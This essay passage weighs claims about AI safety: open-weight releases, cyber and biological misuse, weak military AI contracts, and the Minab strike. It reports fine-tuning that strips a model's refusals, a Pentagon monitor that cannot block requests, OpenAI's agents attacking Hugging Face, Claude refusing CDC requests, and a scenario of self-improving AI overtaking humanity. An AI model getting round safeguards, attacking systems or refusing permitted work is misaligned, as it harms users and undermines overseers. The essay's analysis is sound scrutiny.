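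Open weights also give people less than an open-source release does. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, explains in the lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) that an open-source release includes the training data and code, so that others can reproduce the model. The non-profit Ai2 does this with its OLMo models. But Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its data. People who download one of these models can keep it for good, but they can't build its successor and depend on the developer to publish that too.

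### What Meta, Mistral and the Chinese developers provide

Meta's position on open models changed in about a year. In July 2024 it published the weights of Llama 3.1, along with a letter in which Zuckerberg argued that open models would spread power and be safer than closed ones, because more people could inspect them. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025). Meta then kept its next flagship model, Muse Spark, closed.

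The August 2026 essay promised "some" open models, and Meta has kept that promise. It released Muse Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), on the same day as the essay (SiliconANGLE, *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*, 2026). A much larger model with 816 billion parameters followed on October 15. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says it can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers, which is modest hardware for a model that large but more than most households can afford. The licence has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model free of charge, so Meta still has some say over who builds a business on it.

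Meta therefore releases open weights for some of its models, offers cheap access through its own apps, and competes with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It has done less to spread power within the company. The board is gaining a say over releases, but Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes that elect the board.

Mistral makes a narrower case. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave it a failing grade for safety, and Mistral told Axios that the institute's method penalised open-source developers. Mistral said its customers decide how to adapt and deploy its models and can "build in the specific safety controls their context requires". A bank would do this, but a criminal who downloads the same model would leave the controls out, and Mistral would have no way of knowing.

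Mistral also called open, independently scrutinised models "the check on that concentration of power". Outsiders can study open weights in ways that a closed developer would not allow. But they can't learn from the weights what Mistral tested before release or what would make it hold a model back, and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. In 2025, Mistral also kept the weights of Mistral Medium 3 closed.

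The Chinese developers have done the most to make capable model weights public. Mozilla reported that in September 2026 the top four models on one widely used index were closed and the next four were open. Moonshot, however, published Kimi K3 under a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Alibaba has kept some of its largest models closed, including Qwen3-Max.

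These releases also create competition, because any company with enough chips can host an open model and undercut the developer. Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the closed leader at 60 per cent of the price. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fear that open models could badly damage Anthropic's and OpenAI's profit margins. Zuckerberg should welcome that, since a company that can't raise its prices has less power over its customers. The competition argument is probably the best-supported part of the case for spreading AI, and it doesn't depend on any theory about superintelligence.

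### When wide access helps defenders more than attackers

Zuckerberg bases his security argument on a comparison with open-source software, which he says has proven more secure because more people can find and fix its flaws. Open-source software's security record is mixed. OpenSSL, an open-source program that protected much of the internet's traffic, contained the serious "Heartbleed" flaw for about two years before anyone reported it in 2014. Model weights also differ from source code, which a programmer can read, correct and send to everyone in a new version. Nobody can yet read a large model's weights that way, and people who have downloaded a dangerous model have no obligation to replace it with a safer one.

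Zuckerberg's argument is stronger for software that AI can repair. Defenders and attackers look for the same flaws, and once a defender fixes a flaw, no attacker can use it. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that more investment by both sides can favour attackers at first and defenders later, once defenders have found nearly all the flaws. If AI follows that pattern, Zuckerberg could be right about the long run but wrong about the next few years.

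In the short run, whether spreading AI widely is safer depends a lot on how quickly software fixes reach users. Suppose a criminal needs 20 days to turn a published fix into an attack on people who don't have it yet, and users receive the fix after 21 days. They are exposed for one day. Now give both sides the same AI, which cuts the criminal's work to one day. If the fix still takes 21 days to arrive, users are exposed for 20 days. Their exposure returns to one day only if the software's maker uses AI to deliver the fix within two days.

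Researchers at Epoch AI tested this with Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3 and the Firefox browser. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, publishes some security fixes before users receive them. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that the model turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A user only had to visit a malicious website for the attack to work, but a criminal would still have to set up the website and attract visitors.

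Many important systems update slowly. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 used a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, and it disrupted about a third of the health service trusts in England. Hospitals like these would not have been safer just because someone else had an excellent tool for finding flaws.

So far, widely available hacking ability has caused trouble but no disaster. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits Lambert's earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic's Claude Mythos had leaked in April. GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level of hacking ability, and little seemed to have changed a month after its release. Then, in what people called "Black October", there was a rush of reports of critical flaws in popular software, and more hacks were reported. Lambert largely stands by the original judgement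 but is nervous about it, and now doubts that "fine" was the right word for a forced and expensive change in how companies maintain software.

The number of reported flaws can't show whether spreading AI widely is safer, because it rises whether defenders or attackers find more of them. The damage from successful attacks would be a better measure, ideally for organisations with and without their own security staff.

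Open models have one clear advantage for defenders. A closed developer's filter often can't tell whether someone asking about a flaw wants to fix it or exploit it, so it may block both kinds of user. Zuckerberg notes that Hugging Face used widely available open models to repair weaknesses after the July attack by OpenAI's agents. A hospital or small software firm can do the same without asking an AI company to approve it as a trusted customer.

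### Why biology may be different

People can't be protected against a new virus as quickly as software can be updated. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December, and manufacturers then had to make enough for billions of people. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, made this point to TIME about Zuckerberg's 2024 letter, warning that a virus can kill people within days but a treatment may take years to reach them.

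The balance of power also does less to restrain someone who wants to kill at random than it does to restrain companies and governments, which have something to lose. As an invented example, suppose one person in 100 million would try to start a pandemic if they could. If 10,000 employees of AI companies have the means, the expected number of attempts is 0.0001. If two billion people have the means, the expected number is 20, and everyone else can stop those attempts only if the defences work in time. The number of people with access therefore matters more for biology than for legal advice.

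Zuckerberg says the risk calls for humility. People have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because there is less money in it than in cyberattacks. Another explanation is that people who want to cause mass death usually lack the skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and a motive, but when it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, nobody fell ill because it had used a harmless vaccine strain. A capable AI model could supply the missing expertise, so the rarity of past attacks may be a poor guide to future risk.

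He sensibly proposes that governments control dangerous physical materials more tightly, which he expects to be easier than regulating knowledge, and approve new treatments faster. If both worked well, the case against wide access would be much weaker. But these defences would take years to build, and he doesn't suggest holding back capable models until they are ready.

The weakest part of his position is the plan to change strategy if harmful examples appear. A developer with a closed model could tighten its filters the same day, but nobody can withdraw weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. If the harm is a contagious disease, the first example could itself be the disaster.

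### What happens to safeguards once weights are public

After a model is released openly, the only safeguards that remain are the refusals trained into it. Studies since 2023 have repeatedly found that a small amount of further training can remove most of these refusals, at little cost and without much loss of ability. For some models, even that isn't necessary. NIST reported that when British and American government testers tried Kimi K3, its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive hacking.

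A more durable approach is to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed documents related to biological threats from the training data of small language models. The filtered models still lacked this knowledge after substantial later training on such material, and their other abilities declined little. But they could still use dangerous information they were given, so filtering offers less protection when a model can search for documents.

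Developers can also test how dangerous a model would be if misused. Before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained a copy to be as capable as they could make it at biology and hacking. That copy was less capable than o3, OpenAI's leading closed model, and only slightly better at biology than existing open models. This is the right kind of test for an open release because it measures how dangerous a determined attacker could make the model.

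Meta says it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and that the model met the company's thresholds for release. People who download the model can try to undo that training, so anyone checking Meta's claim should look for results from both the published version and a version deliberately altered to remove its refusals.

### How Moonshot cut Kimi's hacking skills

Moonshot went further than most open developers in preparing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 by removing material related to cyberattacks from the model's training data and from the practice tasks used in later training. It tried to preserve the model's general programming skills. The company said it did not want to publish open weights that would extend the absolute limit of cyber capability, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on a Reuters report.

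*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives Moonshot's results from its own test of exploiting real software flaws. The released model solved 81 per cent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills. The earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3 per cent, and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, solved 85.7 per cent.

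The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. A model that is very good at writing and debugging software has already learned much of what a hacker needs, and Moonshot wanted to keep those software skills because its customers pay for them.

Whether the release made the world less safe depends on what the model is compared with. In a 2024 paper on open models, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that critics should measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. Kimi K3.1 Pro added little risk compared with DeepSeek's model, but a great deal compared with the open models of a year earlier. If every developer compares its new model only with the latest open rival, each can truthfully say it added almost no risk, even as the hacking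 ability available to everyone keeps rising.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's account of the cuts unusually frank for a product launch, but notes that nobody outside the company could check its numbers until the weights were released. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested the model on simulated computer networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that, on three new networks, the model performed about as well as a closed model Anthropic released in June. No open model had reached that level before. Moonshot deserves credit for measuring the danger and giving up some performance to reduce it, but the model it published is still good at hacking.

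### How far open models lag behind

The five-month gap between Claude Mythos 5 and the release of Kimi's weights is typical of recent measurements. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures an open model's lag by finding the first publicly available closed model to match its score on an index of general ability. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier, was 177 days behind.

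Hacking ability has spread more slowly. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in October the best open model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months in the summer, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

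These figures probably understate the lead of the closed developers. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. Tests can also miss weaknesses that matter at work. Mantell and Stewart write that when Epoch AI gave six models realistic tasks from its own offices, open models struggled even with the well-defined ones.

A closed developer that blocks hacking requests on its own model delays wide access to AI hacking abilities by perhaps half a year, until open models catch up. The delay is useful if defenders spend it repairing software, though a shrinking gap gives them less time. But the company can't describe its filters as a lasting barrier while open models follow so closely.

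The lag also weakens Zuckerberg's argument. He writes that even a two-month lead in AI is "incredibly valuable". If so, people who rely on models three to six months old are at a serious disadvantage to those who have the latest ones, and publishing weights doesn't give everyone equal power. Open models let the public use AI that is a few months behind the best. That is worth having, particularly if the alternative is a permanent monopoly, but it falls short of the balance he describes.

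### Who has the computing power

People who download a model also need computers to run it. Even compressed to half a byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes, which is more than the two Apple computers that run Muse Spark Open can hold in memory. Most people would have to rent machines from a cloud company, which gives that company some of the control that the developer gave up.

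Computing power also determines how much work a model can do. Suppose a small firm and a large government agency both download the same weights. If the firm can run 10 copies and the agency 100,000, the agency has 10,000 times as much AI labour. Releasing the weights openly does not change how computing power is distributed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 per cent to China.

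Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that governments and other large institutions could use their greater computing power to keep bad actors in check, and in 2026 he added that defenders would sometimes have more advanced models too. That may be true, but it means the public stays safe because large institutions are much stronger than individuals, an inequality that the rest of his essay warns against. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told TIME in 2024 that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent", and that authoritarian states would probably use open models to strengthen their hold on power.

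He could reconcile the two by explaining how institutions can be strong enough to stop an attacker but not strong enough to dominate everyone else. Democracies try to do this with courts, elections and a free press. Those checks depend on law and public pressure, and can exist whether or not any company publishes its model weights.

### If one system improves itself

Zuckerberg himself raises the hardest problem for his plan. He accepts that a self-improving AI might find how to get 100 times as much intelligence, or more, from the same electricity. Such a system could run on a fraction of the world's computing power and still have more effective power than "everyone else combined".

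A system could need only a very small fraction of the world's computing power to overtake everyone else combined. If it controls a share *s* and uses it *k* times as efficiently as everyone else uses theirs, it has effective power of *ks* against their 1 − *s*. It overtakes them when *s* is greater than 1/(1 + *k*). With Zuckerberg's figure of 100 for *k*, the threshold is 1/101, or just under 1 per cent.

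His main remedy is for Meta, other laboratories and cloud companies to build so much computing capacity that the great majority can serve people's own goals, leaving enough for self-improvement to keep up with rivals. By his own numbers, this would not be enough. If 90 per cent of the world's computing power served people and 10 per cent went to a system that was 100 times as efficient, the system would have about 11 times as much effective computing power as everyone else. People could keep up only if their agents received the same improvements quickly, so how quickly discoveries spread matters more than how many data centres Meta builds.

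Open models would also be less valuable during rapid self-improvement, because a lag that does little harm today could then leave the public far behind. A three-month lead would give the leader an advantage of about 19 per cent if AI's capacity for useful work doubled every year, but an eightfold advantage if it doubled every month.

Zuckerberg suggests that several laboratories might reach this stage at about the same time and check one another, but he admits there may be no good reason to expect the resulting systems to be benevolent. He also says that any laboratory that doesn't let its AI direct a lot of computing power towards improving itself will fall behind, which gives Meta a reason to join the race he is worried about. Amodei sees the same danger and wants laws to slow the race, whereas Zuckerberg warns that delaying American releases by even a month could give foreign rivals the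 lead.

Even a lasting balance among AI systems might not leave people in charge. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do that work more cheaply, competition will push institutions to rely on it, and ordinary people will lose influence without anyone seizing power. Zuckerberg's answer is that personal agents will make people more capable and more valuable. That may be true while a person and an agent achieve more together than the agent could alone, but he gives no reason to think they still would if the agent were superintelligent.

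## Checking the claim that serving national security is safer

Another argument about safety starts from Zuckerberg's fear that foreign rivals will take the lead. Its advocates hold that the gravest danger from AI is a hostile state with better AI, so the safer developer is the one that strengthens its own state and leaves decisions about lawful use to the elected government. People in free countries have good reason to take that danger seriously. The conclusion about developers is weaker, because legislators have not kept up with what AI makes possible. In 2026 a dispute over lawful use led the US government to declare Anthropic, an American company, a security risk.

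### Whether a national lead makes people safer

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known case for an American lead over China in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, and he argued that a comfortable lead would also leave time for safety work. A country two years ahead can stop for six months to fix a dangerous model and still be ahead, which isn't possible with a two-month lead.

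A lead only helps in this way if somebody is willing to give up some of it. Zuckerberg thinks even a month is too much to give up, and a government that never finds its lead large enough will never slow down. Amodei is also afraid of China getting ahead, but he wants to use some of the American lead for safety.

Rivals also react. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice*, in which each team could gain speed by skimping on safety. In the model, the danger grew with more teams and more hostility between them, and it could grow further when teams knew how close their rivals were. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that if a state were about to dominate others through AI, they would sabotage its projects first.

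The threat from hostile states is real. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, succeeding in a few cases. But Claude is American, so building better AI in the US had not stopped a rival from using it.

### Supply, lawful use and denial

A developer can serve national security by supplying its country's armed forces, by accepting any lawful use, or by keeping AI away from adversaries. Developers often do one of these without the others.

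Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have all supplied the American military. A developer that accepts any lawful use goes further, because it gives up the right to set its own limits. Denying rival states the technology involves export controls on chips, refusing customers in those states, and protecting model weights from theft.

Anthropic supplied the military and campaigned to keep AI from adversaries, but refused to allow every lawful use of its models. Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies in November 2024, but anyone could already download the weights. Reuters reported that month that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on an older version. A company that says it supports national security should therefore explain whether it means supplying the military, keeping AI from adversaries, or allowing every lawful use.

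### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

According to its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put models on the U.S. government's classified networks, in June 2024. The fullest public account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let defence customers use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but its terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

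In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. The Hacker News' *Pentagon Designates Anthropic* quotes a Pentagon memorandum that also rejected models with ideological "tuning", the same complaint that motivated the federal order on truth-seeking AI.

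Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential goods, to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile because together they implied that Claude was both too dangerous to use and essential.

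Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving some agencies six months to phase them out, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. That night OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon (Liang, 2026, *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*). Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning his under secretary, Emil Michael, who had written the memorandum justifying it, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

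### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two places. It won in San Francisco and lost in Washington.

The San Francisco case concerned a law that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a sensitive system. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising the government. She noted that Anthropic could not access, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had it, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

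The Washington case concerned a 2018 law with a broader definition. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that this law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. On September 25, two of three appeals judges held that the definition didn't require a bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic couldn't alter a model it had delivered, but it trained the newer versions the Pentagon would need. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not to punish it for its opinions.

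Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words in the law, such as "sabotage", and concluded that Congress had meant deceptive acts, not an open refusal to permit certain uses. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but Lin's ruling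 protects Anthropic's other business.

iNews24, a South Korean news site, cites a BBC report of October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, after missing its end-of-August target because so many systems depended on it. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, said the replacement had no operational impact. The Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

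Neither court found that Claude was less reliable or easier to misuse than its rivals. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two judges in Washington worried during the oral argument in May that the model was unpredictable, and that one called it "a fundamental black box". Both descriptions fit every large language model, including those that replaced Claude. A buyer outside the Pentagon should therefore read "supply-chain risk" as describing a dispute over control.

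### Who should set the limits

The government's practical worry, which had some basis, is that a model might refuse an order in the middle of an operation. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude was refusing some of its requests, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had offered to consider exceptions to one of their limits if the department called them in real time. Commanders would not want to depend on such a call during an attack.

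The democratic argument is that voters can remove a president but not Dario Amodei. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer argued that a company may decline the government's business, but can't both become part of military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

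Anthropic gave a different reason for each exception. It considered current models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, which could endanger American troops as well as civilians. It said mass domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights, and told the department that existing law "was not written to address" what AI makes possible. American agencies can, for instance, buy location records that they would need a warrant to demand from a phone company. An AI system could turn millions of these records into a file on every citizen, which would be too much work for a few analysts. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) denied wanting any part in operational decisions, and he had repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

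Anthropic's stated reason for the weapons exception is that models are not reliable enough. Testing could settle that claim, and the reason would disappear if models became reliable enough. No test could settle the surveillance exception, in which an unelected company claims to protect citizens from their elected government. That position is awkward, but the government's appeal to democracy is also weak, since Congress has never voted to allow AI surveillance on this scale. A law expressly permitting or prohibiting such surveillance would settle the question better than either side's contract.

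Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* argues that Anthropic brought some of this on itself. AI developers spent years comparing their technology to nuclear weapons, and if the comparison is right, an elected government has a better claim than a company to control it. This is a fair criticism, but democracies also divide control of nuclear weapons among several institutions. When a technology is very dangerous, courts and legislators have reason to watch the executive more closely.

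Anthropic's refusal may have protected few people in practice. The Pentagon found other suppliers within months, and if they permit what Anthropic would not, the refusal changed little except who sells the software. Anthropic's limit is not a veto, because a customer can avoid it by changing suppliers. To prevent either use, Anthropic would need its rivals to refuse it too, or Congress to prohibit it.

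### OpenAI's claim to have more guardrails

In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI claimed that its agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's". It listed three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

Stated in full, the claim is that from February 2026 OpenAI's agreement protects Americans from mass surveillance, and people anywhere from AI-directed weapons and automated high-stakes decisions, better than any earlier classified agreement did. The claimed reason is that OpenAI keeps technical control of its models as well as contractual rights. OpenAI claimed more guardrails, not stronger ones, but elsewhere on the page it also claimed "better guarantees". The claim about guarantees matters more, because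 a contract with five weak limits can protect people less than one with two firm limits.

| | Anthropic's terms before the dispute | OpenAI's published terms, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, lawful or not | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of weapons where law or policy requires human control |
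| Automated high-stakes decisions | Not one of the two exceptions | None that legally need a human's approval |
| Control after delivery | No access to the model or sight of its use | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud, with its own filters |
| Company staff | Respond to feedback and requests | Cleared engineers and safety researchers work with the government |

OpenAI has the better case on technical control. Lin found that Anthropic's limits were purely contractual, with no technical means of enforcing them. The defence version of Claude had a monitor that scored risky requests, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything. OpenAI says it can run and update filters itself and check independently that nobody crosses its red lines. If those filters work as described, which no outsider can check in a classified system, OpenAI could notice a breach that Anthropic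 would have missed.

Anthropic's prohibitions were firmer than OpenAI's. OpenAI's contract allows "all lawful purposes" and prohibits the independent direction of weapons only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and a senior review of many new weapons, but it does not ban autonomous weapons, and a defence secretary can rewrite it. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* also concludes that OpenAI's contract permits a use if law and policy do, whereas Anthropic's would not.

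OpenAI replies that its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes won't loosen it. The published wording only partly supports this. It cites the directive on autonomous weapons by date, January 25, 2023, but the clause about human control refers to law and policy in general, without a date.

The surveillance terms changed within days. The original version prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information and cited the laws that already govern intelligence work. Critics replied that agencies had used those laws to collect Americans' communications before. The Hacker News reports that Mike Masnick of the blog Techdirt called one of them, Executive Order 12333, among the largest loopholes. On March 2, OpenAI announced an amendment under which the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use its system for domestic surveillance of Americans.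 The amendment covers personal data bought from brokers. OpenAI also said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement.

The amendment was a real improvement, especially on purchased data, which had worried Anthropic. But OpenAI had made its claim about guardrails two days before one of the most important ones was in place. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave room for information about Americans that an agency collects while looking for something else, and the amendment did not change the clause on weapons.

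OpenAI's other protection against autonomous weapons is to keep its models in the cloud. This rules out some weapons, such as a drone that has to make its own decisions when an enemy jams its radio, because the drone would need a model on board. But a model in a data centre can still help choose targets for weapons that people launch, which is how the US military mostly uses AI in targeting today.

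Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a message to staff that leaked in March. He later apologised for the message's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views. Judging by the published terms, "safety theater" was too harsh, because cloud control is a substantial safeguard. But OpenAI had not established its comparison with Anthropic's original contract either. It qualified the comparison with "based on what we know", and the public has seen only extracts from OpenAI's own contract.

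The Pentagon's position on control is odd given this contract. Michael justified excluding Anthropic partly by saying it could alter guardrails during operations, but Lin found that it could not do this for deployed models. OpenAI openly keeps "full discretion" over its safety systems and can update them while the military is using the model. The Pentagon evidently accepts a supplier with that power if it has agreed to all lawful uses.

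### What xAI and Mistral expect of their customers

xAI mostly puts responsibility for use on the user. Axios reported in February 2026 that the company had agreed to let the Pentagon use Grok in classified systems for any lawful purpose. When Trump ordered agencies to drop Claude, Musk took the administration's side and said that "Anthropic hates Western Civilization". xAI's acceptable-use policy for the public leaves people free to use Grok as they see fit if they obey the law and do no harm, and its first answer to the scandal over sexualised images was to warn users of the consequences.

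That approach assumes that someone can hold the user to account. Police can sometimes trace a person who makes an illegal image, but a military user works in secret, and the government that would have to investigate is also the customer. xAI eventually restricted its image tool because warnings were not enough. Outsiders would find it much harder to discover a similar failure on a classified network.

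Mistral also leaves safety controls to its customers, as it told Axios in July, but it serves a different nation. France's armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement with the company in January 2026, and Mistral has worked with the German defence company Helsing since 2025. For a French official, relying on an American model is a security risk because the US government could restrict access to it. A ministry that runs its own copy of an open-weight model avoids that risk but takes on all the responsibility for what the model does.

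### The strike on a school in Minab

These arguments can involve civilian deaths, as the war that began the day after Trump's order showed. On February 28, 2026, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, report at least 157 deaths, including 120 schoolchildren and at least 26 staff. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, puts the number at over 170 and cites a New York Times report that an investigation had found the United States responsible.

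According to Futurism's account of the Times report, the same investigation found that officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. According to a later Los Angeles Times report, summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst had noted changes at the site years before the strike, but the people preparing the attack missed the note, and the systems holding the information did not communicate with one another.

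Reporters have also established that the military was using AI on a large scale. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that it hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Its main AI tool was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which included Claude as one component. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes Maven as a platform that combines many data streams for intelligence and targeting.

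People disagree about whether AI contributed to this strike. Anonymous officials told the Times that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard compound was a fixed site that had probably been on a target list for years, whereas the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News that Claude did not draw up lists of targets, but The Decoder reports that Claude, as part of Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

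Later reporting cast some doubt on the denials. By November, according to Newsweek, press accounts citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Amodei said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had not published its findings by November 26.

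The question may never be settled for many other strikes. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that when journalists asked about an earlier attack, a military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether specific strikes had used AI. Without records of which strikes used AI, neither a developer nor the military can show that its AI did no harm.

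The American military also made deadly mistakes before it had this technology. Lawfare cites a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike there that killed 10 civilians. Better software might have connected the analyst's note in the Minab case to the target list, but it can also speed up the rest of the process so much that nobody checks the targets.

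Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person with AI can now do it in four hours. If those 50 people each worked ten eight-hour days, they spent about four hours on each strike, compared with 14.4 seconds for the one person with AI. Planning is only part of vetting, and lawyers and analysts may have reviewed a fixed target long before, but 14.4 seconds isn't enough time to discover that a building has since become a school.

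Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon all offer some form of human decision as a safeguard. In every published account of Minab, humans approved the strike. They had bad information, and the person who could have corrected it was not involved in the decision. Neither Anthropic's exception for fully autonomous weapons nor OpenAI's red line would have prevented the attack, because neither covers a weapon that people choose to launch. A promise that a human makes the final decision is worth more if the developer or the military also states what that person must check, how long they have, whether they can see where the data came from, and how often they say no.

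### American tests of Chinese models

When "safer" refers to national security, it always means safer for a particular nation. An Iranian parent, for example, would not agree that AI is safer because it strengthened the American military. The choice of nation affects even tests that look technical.

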